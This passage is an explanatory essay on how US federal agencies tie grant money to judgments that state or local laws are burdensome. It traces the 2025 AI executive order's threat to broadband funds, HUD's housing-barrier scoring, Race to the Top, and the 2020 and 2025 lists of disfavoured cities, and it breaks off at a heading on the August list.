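# How US agencies turn judgments of regulatory burden into grant decisions

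## How federal grants are decided, and where a judgment of burden enters

US agencies sometimes decide which states receive federal money by judging whether a state's laws are too burdensome. In a current case, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Congress created this $42.45 billion programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The part at stake, known as non-deployment funds, is what remains after states have paid for building networks. About $21 billion remained in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*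 (2026), and some of that will now go to one more round of building.

The order does not define "onerous". It gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation naming onerous laws, which must at least identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to make disclosures in violation of the Constitution. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had published neither the evaluation nor a companion notice tying broadband money to it. On June 30, Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Three months later, senators from both parties were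 still pressing for guidance on the leftover money, as Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Until the department publishes its list, a state legislator weighing an AI bill cannot look up whether the bill would cost the state its share.

This difficulty predates AI. Officials have put similar language in housing, school and health grants since 2004, and what they could do with it depended on how each grant worked.

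### Formula and discretionary grants

A formula grant goes to eligible recipients in amounts set by a fixed rule. The Small Business Development Centers programme, for example, divides its money among states by population (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Grants-in-Aid Administration*, 2026). Agencies still have some discretion over formula grants, because a loosely written statute may leave them to define the formula's terms. For a discretionary, or competitive, grant, applicants submit proposals and the agency picks the winners and usually the amounts.

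The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Bullock uses "discretionary" in the budget sense, contrasting these grants with mandatory programmes such as Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Congress controls discretionary spending through appropriation acts, while mandatory spending generally follows eligibility criteria and payment formulas in other laws (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). A grant can therefore be discretionary without being awarded competitively. The four largest discretionary grant programmes of 2024 were highways ($53 billion), rental assistance ($33 billion), schools with poor pupils ($20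 billion) and disaster relief ($19 billion), according to *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Highway and school aid go out largely by formula, so the pool that officials can award or refuse on a judgment about the applicant is smaller than the discretionary total. The distinction matters for the AI order, which also has every agency review its "discretionary grant programs" and leaves that term undefined too.

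Medicaid made up 56.8 per cent of federal grants to state and local governments in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025). The Pew Charitable Trusts put it at 69.9 per cent of grants to states in fiscal 2026. Federal funds supplied 36.1 per cent of all state revenue in fiscal 2022, but the share was about half in Louisiana and Alaska and less than 30 per cent in California, so the same threat to withhold money would matter more in some states than in others.

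BEAD doesn't fit neatly into either type of grant. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money, and NTIA announced the shares of 56 states and territories in June 2023. But states also needed NTIA's approval for their spending plans, and in June 2025, as Bullock recounts, the agency rescinded its approval of everything except construction. An agency can therefore control when grant money is paid out and on what terms, even when a formula sets each state's share.

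### The life of a grant

The United States Marine Highway Program, a small competitive programme run by the Department of Transportation, illustrates the usual sequence. It pays for projects that put more of the country's navigable waterways to use. Like every grant programme, it is based on a statute, in which Congress typically names the agency, the eligible recipients and activities, and the method of allocation. Congress usually provides the money in a separate appropriations act. The department can add its own regulations, and it follows the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide grant rules that OMB assembled in 2014 from eight older circulars.

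Next the department publishes a notice of funding opportunity, or funding notice, which sets out who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications and what terms the winners must accept. Suppose a state port agency applies for money to move containers by barge. Reviewers look at its proposed site, its budget and how well the project meets the notice's merit criteria, and department officials choose among the applications. If the port agency wins, it receives an award agreement, and accepting the award binds it to the agreement's terms and conditions.

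After making an award, agencies generally pay it out in stages, either advancing money for costs about to fall due or reimbursing costs the recipient has already paid, so the government still holds part of the award for most of a project's life. If the port agency breaks a term, the department can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs or terminate the award. A clause that OMB added to the Uniform Guidance in 2020 also lets agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities, where the law allows it.

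The Congressional Research Service ranks these documents with the statute at the top, regulations beneath it, and agency guidance and the terms of the individual award at the bottom. No lower document can expand what the statute permits. Judgments of burden tend to enter near the bottom, in a notice or an award term, because an agency can write those quickly and without a vote in Congress, and most of the legal problems start at that level.

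### Five points of entry

A burden criterion is any test that makes funding depend on whether officials judge a state's or locality's laws burdensome, onerous, restrictive or a barrier. An agency can apply one at five points in the life of a grant.

Eligibility is decided first. A state that fails the test cannot receive the money, however good its plans. The AI order would treat the non-deployment funds this way.

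In scoring, a judgment of burden can raise or lower an applicant's rank. In 2004, the Department of Housing and Urban Development began giving extra points to applicants in places that had removed regulatory barriers to affordable housing. A point or two can change the outcome only when the contest is close, so the effect of a scoring criterion depends on the applicants as much as on the notice.

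An award condition takes effect after a state has won its grant. Under Condition 50 of the BEAD terms, a state that accepts its grant must agree that for 14 years it will not enforce its broadband regulations, including any it has yet to pass, against internet providers that receive the money (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). California accepted its $1.42 billion grant in early November 2026 but disputed the condition (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

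With a designation list, one office names the places or laws that fail, and other agencies consult the list when they make their own funding decisions. In September 2020 the Justice Department named New York City, Portland and Seattle under a presidential memorandum aimed at restricting grants to such cities, though they were accused of tolerating disorder, not of overregulating. Because many programmes use the same list, a mistaken designation affects all of them.

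Last, an agency can delay the money or terminate an award. The non-deployment funds have already been delayed: the Commerce Department put off its guidance in March 2026, and states were still waiting at the end of September. Roth attributed the wait to caution about getting measurable results, and there is no evidence that state AI laws caused it. In June an Associated Press report, which ran as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state under the order. Delay is the hardest of the five to contest, because a state can challenge the wording of a funding notice or an award term in court, but a late payment gives it no wording to challenge. Bullock thinks the prospect of money denied or held up for years could by itself put some states off passing AI laws, even if they would eventually win a lawsuit.

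An agency can use more than one of these approaches. Trump's order calls for a list of onerous state AI laws and bars the states on it from the leftover broadband money. It also raises the possibility that other agencies could make discretionary grants conditional on a state with a conflicting AI law signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant's performance period.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

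An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can announce a policy and tell agencies how to use the powers they have. The president generally cannot use an order to override state law, although Congress can do so by statute, and cannot give an agency a power over grants that Congress never gave it. Bullock therefore concludes that, under the AI order, a funding bar that would be lawful in a statute may be illegal when an agency imposes it solely on the president's instruction.

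The order's bar on broadband money applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a general clause at the end requires agencies to carry out the whole order consistently with applicable law. The order can therefore affect a grant only as far as the statute behind that grant allows. Bullock suggests that for some programmes Congress may have left the agency free to refuse money for almost any reason. For most, Congress did not anticipate that anyone would withhold money over AI laws.

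Apart from the statute itself, two legal tests matter most. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, a court can set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored relevant facts or gave no reasoned explanation linking them to its choice, but not merely because the judge thinks the choice was unwise.

The Constitution's Spending Clause gives Congress its power to spend, and the Supreme Court has interpreted it as limiting the conditions that can be attached to grants to states. A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the programme's purpose, and must not put so much pressure on the state that it has no real choice.

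A federal court in Rhode Island relied on both tests, and on a lack of statutory authority, when it ruled in November 2025 against immigration conditions that the Department of Transportation had attached to its grants. A state would have a harder time challenging a BEAD decision, because the program's statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Three things that "burden" can mean

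How well a criterion meets these tests depends heavily on what officials mean by burden. The word covers three different complaints, and the AI order includes all three without distinguishing them.

One meaning of burden is compliance cost, which is what a firm spends in money, staff and time to obey the law. In the order's opening section, Trump complains that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". An agency using this meaning could count the firms a law covers, estimate the hours of paperwork and the audit fees, and compare the results across states. It would also have to decide how much cost is too much, and whether to subtract the law's benefits.

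A narrower complaint is that a state law interferes with the funded project by making it slower, more expensive or impossible. The evidence would be a stalled permit or a builder that withdrew. This sense of burden fits the Spending Clause best, since the condition then protects the purpose of the grant. The order invokes it by requiring NTIA to describe how fragmented AI regulation "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments". Bullock cannot think of a realistic case in which transparency duties on AI companies would much affect the building of a broadband network. The argument is stronger for state rules on the internet providers themselves, which Condition 50 covers, but that condition also extends to the providers' business outside the projects that BEAD pays for.

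A law can be onerous because it conflicts with federal policy, meaning that it departs from what the administration wants, even if it involves no cost or interference. The order uses this meaning in its instructions for the list, which direct the Commerce Department to identify onerous laws that conflict with a policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". That policy is one sentence long, and Congress has not enacted the framework it refers to, so there is no text to compare with a state's law. On a broad reading, any state law on AI conflicts with a national framework simply because it is a state law. This meaning gives officials the most freedom and states the least idea how to comply.

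The meaning given to "burden" can decide the outcome for a single law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to write and publish safety protocols. Bullock calls it light-touch because every such developer already does this. Its compliance cost is therefore small, and it has no visible bearing on laying cable in rural counties. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target the law.

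## Points for state and local laws: housing from 2004 and schools in 2009 and 2010

In the March 2004 notice that created its scoring rule, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2004) defined regulatory barriers as laws, requirements and procedures that significantly impede affordable housing "without providing a commensurate or demonstrable health or safety benefit". HUD used nearly the same wording, but added fees to the list, when it invited cities to apply for a reform award. Under this definition, a costly rule is a barrier only if its health or safety benefits don't justify the cost.

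HUD counted zoning, fees and slow permits against a place mainly because it believed they made housing more expensive. A federal commission had estimated in 1991 that such rules raised the cost of building or renovating homes by up to 35 per cent. HUD argued that its housing aid therefore bought less where zoning kept out apartment blocks or old codes required excessive renovation. It also cited Congress, which in 1990 had begun requiring state and local governments to explain how their policies affected the price of housing.

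HUD overstated the estimate when it described what "a 35 percent reduction in development costs" would do for millions of families. The top of the commission's range was 35 per cent, and undoing a 35 per cent increase lowers the cost by only about 26 per cent.

### The 2004 questionnaire

HUD turned the definition into points with a questionnaire, form HUD-27300. Cities and counties, and anyone applying for a project inside them, answered 20 questions about local rules. State agencies, and applicants with projects in unincorporated areas, answered 15 questions about state law. The local questions included whether the town allowed manufactured homes wherever it allowed similar houses built on site, whether permits were approved automatically if officials missed their deadline, and whether the town relaxed its parking requirements for all affordable housing. The favourable answer was yes for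 every local question except the two on minimum building sizes and extra public hearings. Five favourable local answers earned one point and ten earned two. For the state questions, the thresholds were four and eight.

None of the questions measured a rule's cost or benefit. HUD called them "markers" of reform, and it gave credit on several of them for more regulation. A state scored higher if it required every locality that regulates development to have a plan with a housing section, or if it imposed a building code that localities could not amend. The credit is defensible, since a uniform code may well be cheaper for builders than dozens of local ones, but an official who counted rules would have given the state a lower score.

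A town could also earn a point without having changed a rule in decades. It could get the five favourable answers needed by having a comprehensive plan with a housing section, estimating housing needs for the next five years in that plan, keeping its zoning consistent with the plan, setting no minimum house size, and charging developers no impact fees (charges for the roads and sewers that new homes need). Only three of the 20 questions asked what a place had done in the previous five years, and a town could satisfy one of those by holding hearings.

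HUD deliberately made the test this easy. Its first draft, in November 2003, had 13 local questions and six state ones, and commenters objected that few places could claim credit. To help more applicants reach the thresholds, HUD added questions, split up compound ones and dropped one that asked whether a place had impact fees at all. The following month, HUD (2004) corrected an error by letting places without impact fees answer yes to the question about how such fees are set.

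In its general funding notice that May, HUD (2004) fixed the rating factors in each competition at 100 points in total, so a perfect questionnaire was worth only about 2 per cent of the score. *Priority Points*, an item in the trade magazine Builder, said that a point or two could still make a difference because the competitions were tight. But a point or two is a weak reason for a city council to rewrite its zoning code, particularly when the applicant is a local charity and the council gets none of the money.

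Most of the 37 commenters on the draft supported it, but some raised this last problem, that non-profit groups would gain or lose points for laws they had no power to change. Others worried about small rural communities, paperwork, and federal interference in local land use. Some asked HUD to run a pilot, to start with a single point, or to limit the test to programmes that produce housing. HUD refused all three because it wanted to cover as many programmes as possible. The criterion applied even to grants for lead-paint removal, housing counselling and doctoral dissertations. A city's parking rules have little obvious connection to a dissertation, so a criterion this broad is open to the objection that the condition has little to do with the grant.

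Applicants also filled in the questionnaire themselves. HUD did not require the town to complete or sign it, reasoning that the answers should be readily available to the public. For most favourable answers, an applicant had only to give a reference, a web address or a short note of where to find the evidence, along with a contact, and HUD could ask for documents later. Self-reporting matters less here than it would for a claim about staff experience, for example, because anyone can look up a zoning ordinance. Some questions, such as whether a place had begun "major regulatory reforms", left more room for interpretation.

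In 2007, the test's fourth year, HUD asked the public whether it was working (HUD 2007). The notice gave no figures for laws changed or homes built. HUD had earlier requested comments on the questionnaire, a routine step under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and received none. It kept using the form for years afterwards. One version, which HUD estimated would take three hours to complete, had an expiry date of January 2018.

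HUD's research gives a reason to doubt that any national questionnaire could do this job well. In 2008 it published a trial survey of local land-use rules. According to *Fifty Years of Efforts to Reduce Regulatory Barriers*, a history by HUD analyst Blumenthal, the researchers concluded that land-use policies and cultures vary so widely that it was hard to write questions people everywhere would understand in the same way. They also expected the controversy over land use to make some local governments reluctant to answer a federal inquiry.

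### PRO Housing

In 2023 HUD created a separate grant programme, Pathways to Removing Obstacles to Housing (PRO Housing), based on the same idea. The first round gave $85 million to 21 recipients and the second gave $100 million to 18. The third, which closed to applications on August 3, 2026, offers $50 million in about ten grants of $5 million to $10 million each.

Local law now counts for far more. In HUD's *FY26 Pathways to Removing Obstacles to Housing (PRO Housing)*, the funding notice for the third round, 35 of the 100 basic points depend on an applicant's record of removing barriers. An applicant needs 70 points to be considered, and one that earned none for its record could reach only 69, even with full marks on everything else and the four preference points for projects in rural areas and Opportunity Zones. A separate rule bars applicants without a recent record of improving their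 laws from winning an award.

Of those 35 points, 26 are for laws or regulations that the applicant has enacted or put into effect in the past three years. Applicants must cite each law, give its dates and report measurable results, such as days cut from permitting or homes added. HUD judges the quality of the changes rather than their number. These details are much better evidence than a checklist, although a law passed two years ago may have produced few homes yet.

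The 2004 form mostly gave credit for having permissive rules, whenever a place adopted them. With its three-year window, the 2026 notice gives credit for recent change, so a city that allowed apartments everywhere decades ago may have nothing to list, while a restrictive city that has just relaxed its code can do well. Rewarding recent change makes sense if the aim is to persuade places to reform, since money for old laws doesn't lead to new reforms, but the older approach fits better if the aim is to put money where building is easiest.

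The other nine points go to applicants that have adopted best practices from a HUD list, at three points each. Trump set out these practices in a March 2026 executive order on home building, which attributes high prices partly to "onerous mandates at all levels of government". Some practices aim to cut costs, such as capping permit fees or setting deadlines for permit decisions. Others also serve the administration's wider policy aims, such as ending green-energy building requirements and repealing rules that mandate electric appliances and heaters. Those rules can also raise building costs, but the list treats their removal as an improvement without considering what the rules achieve, as HUD's 2004 definition would have required. In a 2021 report on housing supply, HUD declined to name any best practices because a policy's effectiveness depends on the local context.

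A review panel scores the applications, but senior appointees may depart from its recommendations. HUD expected to announce the winners on November 12, 2026. Funding for a further round depends on Congress, which had not settled HUD's 2027 budget when it left for Thanksgiving. Lawmakers had until December 11 to agree on another temporary extension or face a government shutdown, according to *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess* (Johnson, 2026).

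### Race to the Top

The Education Department had already tied a large sum of grant money to state law. The economic stimulus act of February 2009 gave it $4.35 billion for competitive grants to states, and it used about $4 billion of that for the Race to the Top contest. Education Secretary Arne Duncan published draft rules in July 2009 and final rules in November.

The department scored each state out of 500 points. Policies on teachers and principals were worth up to 138, and the state's overall plan and capacity to carry it out up to 125. Standards and tests were worth up to 70, general conditions 55, the worst-performing schools 50 and data systems 47. A further 15 points, all or nothing, went to plans that emphasised science and mathematics.

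Some of these points depended heavily on what state law allowed. Forty were for conditions favourable to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Another 21 were for alternative routes into teaching and school leadership, and ten were for legal power to intervene in failing schools and districts. Together these three items made up 71 points, or 14 per cent of the total. States could earn 20 more by adopting academic standards in common with other states.

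The department set numerical thresholds for how restrictive a charter school law was. Many states cap how many charter schools may open. A state scored in the top band if it had no cap, or if its cap would let charters make up at least 10 per cent of its schools. A cap between 5 and 10 per cent put it in the middle band, and a lower cap put it in the bottom band. A state with no charter law earned no points on this part of the test. The 10 per cent figure is disputable, but legislators could work out which band a bill would put their state in before voting on it.

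The department also barred states from applying if they had any legal barrier to linking pupils' results to individual teachers and principals to evaluate them. California had a law that seemed to create such a barrier, and its legislature changed the law in October 2009.

Five outside reviewers scored each application separately, and the department averaged their totals. Finalists sent teams to Washington to answer questions, and reviewers could then revise their scores. Duncan made the final decisions, but in both rounds he funded states in order of score. The department published the scores and the reviewers' comments.

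Only Delaware and Tennessee won in the first round, in March 2010, with 454.6 and 444.2 points. Kentucky finished ninth with 418.8, which was 25.4 points behind Tennessee. It had no charter school law, so it could not earn most of those 40 points. A charter law could have closed the gap if reviewers had scored the law well and left Kentucky's other scores unchanged.

New Jersey lost the second round because of a clerical error. Ten applicants won that August, and the lowest-scoring, Ohio, had 440.8 points. New Jersey came next with 437.8 and missed a grant of up to $400 million. A five-point question asked states to compare their education spending in 2008 and 2009, and New Jersey lost 4.8 points by supplying figures for the wrong years. With those points it would have had 442.6, ahead of both Ohio and North Carolina, without any change in its score for state laws.

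The three-point gap also shows how much depended on individual reviewers. The final score was the average of five reviewers' scores, so a change of 15 points by one reviewer, or 3 per cent of the 500 available, would move it by three points. Trained readers can easily differ by that much over how convincing a plan is. In *Let's Do the Numbers* (2010), a critique for the Economic Policy Institute, William Peterson and Richard Rothstein argued that the weights were arbitrary and that the choice of Delaware and Tennessee owed more to bias or chance than to real superiority. Their criticism applies most strongly to applicants near the cutoff, and less to the questions on charter caps, where reviewers had a percentage to check.

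### Whether the points changed state law

New York is the clearest case of a state rewriting a law between rounds. It placed fifteenth of 16 finalists in the first round, with 408.6 points. In May 2010, days before the second deadline, its legislature raised the cap on charter schools from 200 to 460. New York then scored 464.8, placed second, and won about $700 million. The new cap cannot account for the whole 56-point gain, because the charter section was worth only 40 points. The state had also passed a law on teacher evaluation and rewritten its application.

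William Howell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same pattern across the country in *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top* (2015). He listed policies that the competition rewarded and recorded which of them each state enacted from 2001 to 2014. Between 2001 and 2008 the average state enacted about 10 per cent of the policies. By 2014 the winners had enacted 88 per cent, the states that applied and lost 68 per cent, and the states that never applied 56 per cent.

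States that applied and lost received no money from the main competition, yet they passed more of the rewarded policies than states that did not apply. Some had changed their laws in order to compete, and states do not usually repeal such laws after losing a grant. The department thus got legislation from many more states than it paid.

It is harder to tell how much of the change the competition caused. Only four states never applied (Alaska, North Dakota, Texas and Vermont), so the comparison group is small. States also chose whether to apply, and those already inclined towards the policies had more reason to do so. Even the four that never applied reached 56 per cent, so something else was also encouraging states to adopt the policies. One possible cause is the department's offer, from 2011, to release states from parts of the No Child Left Behind Act, the main federal school law, if they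 adopted some of the same policies, including new teacher evaluations. Howell also counted enactments, and schools can change little after a state enacts a law on teacher evaluation.

The New York case and Howell's comparison make it likely that the Race to the Top points changed state law, though by less than the raw jump from 10 per cent suggests. There is no similar evidence for HUD's two points. The difference in stakes probably explains much of this. A state education department could tell its legislature that a particular vote was worth up to 40 points towards hundreds of millions of dollars, while form HUD-27300 gave town halls no comparable argument.

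### What publishing the test in advance achieved

Both departments issued a draft, took comments and published the questions before anyone applied. This answers the common complaint that officials can use a word like "barrier" to punish places they dislike. A state that lost points over its charter cap knew the threshold beforehand and could read the reviewers' comments afterwards. It could then raise the cap and apply again, as New York did.

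A published test is also easier to game. Applicants who know that five favourable answers earn a point look for five, and HUD made them easier to find by lengthening the list. Race to the Top had a similar problem, since states could promise reforms that reviewers could not test until years later. HUD's 2026 rule that applicants cite enacted laws and report results is a reasonable answer to both problems, although checking those results takes more work than reading a form.

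Advance notice does little to answer the objection that Washington should not steer these choices at all. Texas refused to enter Race to the Top for that reason. *Housing Affordability Is Attainable through Regulatory Reform*, a comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, takes a middle position on housing. It argues that HUD should have no power to overturn even very bad local policies, but should limit how its money is spent in places whose zoning shuts out the people the money is meant to help. That argument works best where the law affects what the grant funds, as zoning affects subsidised homes, and less well for the dissertation grants.

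The size of the program also weakens the claim that states had no choice. Race to the Top's $4 billion, spread over several years, was well under 1 per cent of what the country spent on public schools in the same period, and a state that stayed out lost only the chance of a grant. The money appealed to states because they were cutting their budgets in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis and had few other sources of new money.

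## Lists of disfavoured places: 2020 and 2025

Race to the Top gave states criteria they could check a bill against before voting on it. In 2020 and 2025, President Trump instead used lists of designated places. The 2020 policy dealt with disorder during protests, and the 2025 policy with states and cities that limit their help to federal immigration agents. Each relied on a label that Congress had never defined, as the AI order does.

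### "Anarchist jurisdictions"

Protests spread across the country after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, and some turned violent. On September 2, Trump responded with a memorandum, *Reviewing Funding to State and Local Government Recipients of Federal Funds* (White House, 2020), in which he blamed several cities for letting the violence continue. He wrote that the government would not fund cities that allowed themselves to become "lawless zones".

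Trump could cite real events. In Seattle, protesters occupied six blocks for more than three weeks, police left their precinct building, and two teenagers died in shootings before the city cleared the area. In Portland, rioters attacked officers at the federal courthouse with Molotov cocktails, and Trump said at least 140 federal officers had been injured. New York had recorded 896 shootings by mid-August, up from 492 in the same period of 2019. Trump also argued that the government should avoid wasting grant money. That is a fair concern, since a new clinic does less good on a street where people are burning buildings, but he didn't name a grant that the unrest had undermined.

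Trump gave Attorney General William Barr 14 days to publish a list of "anarchist jurisdictions", meaning places that had let violence and destruction persist and refused to take reasonable measures against them. Barr was to consider whether a place forbade its police to intervene in widespread or sustained violence, whether it had withdrawn police from an area except briefly for tactical reasons, whether it "disempowers or defunds" its police, and whether it unreasonably refused federal help. He could also weigh any other related factors he deemed appropriate.

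The item on withdrawing police is fairly precise and fits the Seattle occupation, but the others are looser. A city council could not tell whether a 2 per cent budget cut counted as defunding, and the open-ended item let Barr add almost anything. Trump also indicated the outcome before Barr had applied any of the factors, by naming Seattle, Portland and New York as examples of failure and ordering a report on federal money going to those three cities and Washington, D.C.

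Barr published the list on September 21, five days late, in the Justice Department's *Department Of Justice Identifies New York City, Portland And Seattle As Jurisdictions* (2020). The list left out Washington and gave a few bullet points each on New York, Portland and Seattle. Shootings in New York had risen by 177 per cent in July and 166 per cent in August, the city council had cut $1 billion from the police budget, and some district attorneys had declined to prosecute protest-related charges. Portland had seen 100 nights of protest and had cut $15 million from its police budget. The case against Seattle rested mainly on the occupied blocks, where crimes against people had risen by 525 per cent, including 24 additional homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults.

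Barr did not compare the three cities with any others. When the cities sued a month later, they argued in the City of Seattle's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020) that murders had risen across the country and that their murder rates were among the lowest of any big cities. They also said that overall crime in Portland in June and July was lower than a year earlier, and that major crime in Seattle was down 3 per cent for the year. These figures are as selective as Barr's, and the rise in shootings was real. Still, an official who singles out three cities needs to show how they differ from the ones he left out.

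Barr also applied the factors unevenly. He counted police cuts against New York and Portland but didn't mention Seattle's cut of $19.7 million. The only ground he cited against all three cities was that they had rejected federal law enforcement. The cities disputed this, saying they worked with federal agents on task forces and had only insisted on deciding when they needed more.

None of the listed cities had received a draft of the findings or a chance to respond. The memorandum set out no way to appeal. Barr said he hoped the cities would "reverse course". But Seattle had cleared the occupied blocks by July 1, almost three months before he listed it, and nobody had explained what else a city must do to get off the list.

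### From the list to the grants

On the day the list came out, OMB's director, Russell Vought, told agencies to report by October 16 all the money they had provided to the four cities since fiscal 2018 (Vought 2020, *Implementation of Section 2 of Memorandum on Reviewing Funding*). The reports were to cover grants, loans and contracts, including money that reached the cities through their states. The health department reportedly found more than 1,500 awards under 185 programmes, including funding for newborn hearing tests and care for COVID-19 patients.

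Politico reported that officials had focused their search on a $1.8 million grant for treating COVID-19 patients in the Portland area. But the money went to Multnomah County, a separate government that Barr had not listed, according to OPB (2020), Oregon's public broadcaster.

Vought also had to give the agencies guidance by October 2 on how to restrict or disfavour the listed cities, but he had not issued it when the cities sued on October 22. On October 8 the Federal Transit Administration's *Public Transportation COVID-19 Research Demonstration Grant Program* (2020) offered $10 million for projects such as vehicle cleaning and contactless payment. The agency said it would consider applications "in accordance with" Trump's memorandum and consistent with OMB's guidance, which Vought had not yet issued.

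The notice listed five ordinary criteria, including innovation and technical capacity, but did not explain how the designation would affect an applicant's chances. A transit agency in Portland could not know whether the label meant exclusion, a lower rating or nothing. Smart Cities Dive (2020), a trade publication, reported that the federal agency had excluded the three cities, and transport associations accused the agency of "playing politics with safety". According to the cities' complaint, the Transportation Department defended itself by saying that "Presidential directives are not discretionary".

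In the end the label had no visible effect. On January 19, 2021, the day before Trump left office, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) announced $15.8 million for 37 projects, chosen from 104 eligible proposals. Transit operators in all three cities won money, according to Mass Transit's *FTA awards $15.8 million in COVID-19 research grants* (2021). New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority received $600,000, the top amount awarded, to study how the virus travels through the air in transit. Portland received about $439,000 for its streetcars, and King County Metro, which runs Seattle's buses, received $400,000. Only the Portland grant went to a listed city, because the New York authority belongs to the state and Metro to the county. To enforce the designation, the agency would first have had to decide whether a city's label also covered the other governments that serve its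 residents.

### The cities' lawsuit

The cities argued that no statute allowed the attorney general to designate anarchist jurisdictions or to cut their funding on that basis, and that Congress had not passed bills that would have allowed this. They also argued that the factors were too vague to follow and that police budgets had nothing to do with the purposes of the grants.

New York's top lawyer said the designation could cost the city as much as $12 billion, nearly all of the $12.5 billion in federal grants it expected for fiscal 2020. That was a worst case, because Trump had limited the policy to grants that agencies had legal discretion to withhold, and the only notice the cities cited offered $10 million nationwide.

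The designation could hurt a city even if no agency ever refused it a grant. The three cities received much of their federal money as reimbursement and had to balance their budgets, so a listed city had to choose between cutting services in advance and risking a sudden shortfall. The cities made this point in their complaint. Portland was due to start work on its next budget in December.

President Joe Biden revoked the memorandum on February 24, 2021. The next day, in the Justice Department's *Withdrawal of Designation of Anarchist Jurisdictions* (2021), the acting attorney general withdrew the designation and told the department's grant offices to remove it from their solicitations and award decisions. The three cities had got what they wanted, and they ended the case on March 4 with the City of Seattle's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal* (2021). No court had ruled on the memorandum or the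 designation, so whether a president could restrict grants in this way was still an open question when Trump returned to office.

### The May 2025 list of "sanctuary" jurisdictions

A "sanctuary" jurisdiction is usually one that limits how much its police and jails help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). These limits vary, but a typical one concerns detainers, which are ICE requests that a jail hold someone it would otherwise release. The Congressional Research Service notes that places that restrict help with civil immigration enforcement may still let their police help enforce federal criminal immigration law.

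Trump ordered a list of sanctuary jurisdictions on April 28, 2025, in the executive order *Protecting American Communities From Criminal Aliens* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that immigration is a federal responsibility, that other countries must be able to deal with one national government, and that some local officials were obstructing federal law and committing crimes. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that sanctuary policies endangered the public and law enforcement. There is a practical case for her view, because agents can take custody of someone more safely inside a jail than on the street.

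Declining to help federal agents is different from obstructing them. Courts had so far upheld local laws that limit cooperation, according to a report in the Kiowa County Press. Trump's order targeted places that "obstruct the enforcement of Federal immigration laws", but it did not say where refusing to help becomes obstruction. Unlike the 2020 memorandum, it gave no factors for identifying such places.

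The attorney general, in coordination with Noem, had 30 days to publish the list. The two then had to notify each place on it, and agencies had to identify grants and contracts to suspend or terminate, "as permitted by law". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Protects American Communities from Criminal Aliens* (2025) promised places a chance to correct their non-compliance. On paper this was an improvement on 2020, although places would be notified only after the government had published their names.

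Noem's department published the list on May 29. The Economic Policy Institute's *EO targeting sanctuary cities for federal funding cuts* counted more than 500 places on it, and Filter's *DOJ Posts Revised, Much Shorter List of Immigrant “Sanctuary Jurisdictions”* counted more than 600. Nearly 400 were counties, according to the National Association of Counties' *DOJ releases updated list of designated sanctuary jurisdictions* (2025). The department said it had considered factors such as whether a place called itself a sanctuary, withheld information from ICE or gave legal protections to immigrants without legal status. It didn't say which factor applied to which place.

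Objections came at once, many from places that supported Trump. Huntington Beach, California, was on the list even though its council had formally declared it a non-sanctuary city. Las Vegas said it had never been a sanctuary city and did not know why the department had listed it. Smart Cities Dive reported that Warren County, Ohio, also disputed its listing. Some entries had misspelled names or the wrong labels.

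The most damaging criticism came from the president of the National Sheriffs' Association, Kieran Donahue, an Idaho sheriff and Trump supporter. He said that the department had made the list without "any input, criteria of compliance, or a mechanism for how to object", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project recorded that the list was gone from the department's website by June 1. Noem said on television the same day that the government was still using it.

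### Why the first list had so many errors

The department published no evidence for individual entries. Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours stricter enforcement, made this criticism in FOX6's *Trump administration publishes list of ‘sanctuary jurisdictions’*. The lack of evidence matters for accuracy as well as fairness. If officials had needed to cite an ordinance or a jail policy for each entry, they would probably have found Huntington Beach's resolution while looking for one.

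The department also did not check the names with people who knew the local policies. A call to the county sheriff would have settled many cases, since sheriffs run most county jails and decide how to handle ICE's requests. The department planned to notify each place after publication, when the errors were already public.

Overlapping governments may explain some of the more surprising entries. California law limits how every local police force in the state can help immigration agents, so even a city whose council opposes sanctuary policies is subject to one. That could justify listing Huntington Beach, although its council cannot repeal the state law. Several city officials in San Diego County said their listing confused them, and one mayor said local officers could help ICE in some cases. The county later appeared on the second list, so the department may have applied the county's policy,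 or the state's, to cities that had not chosen it.

Time was short as well. Thirty days is very little for judging thousands of local governments.

### The August list

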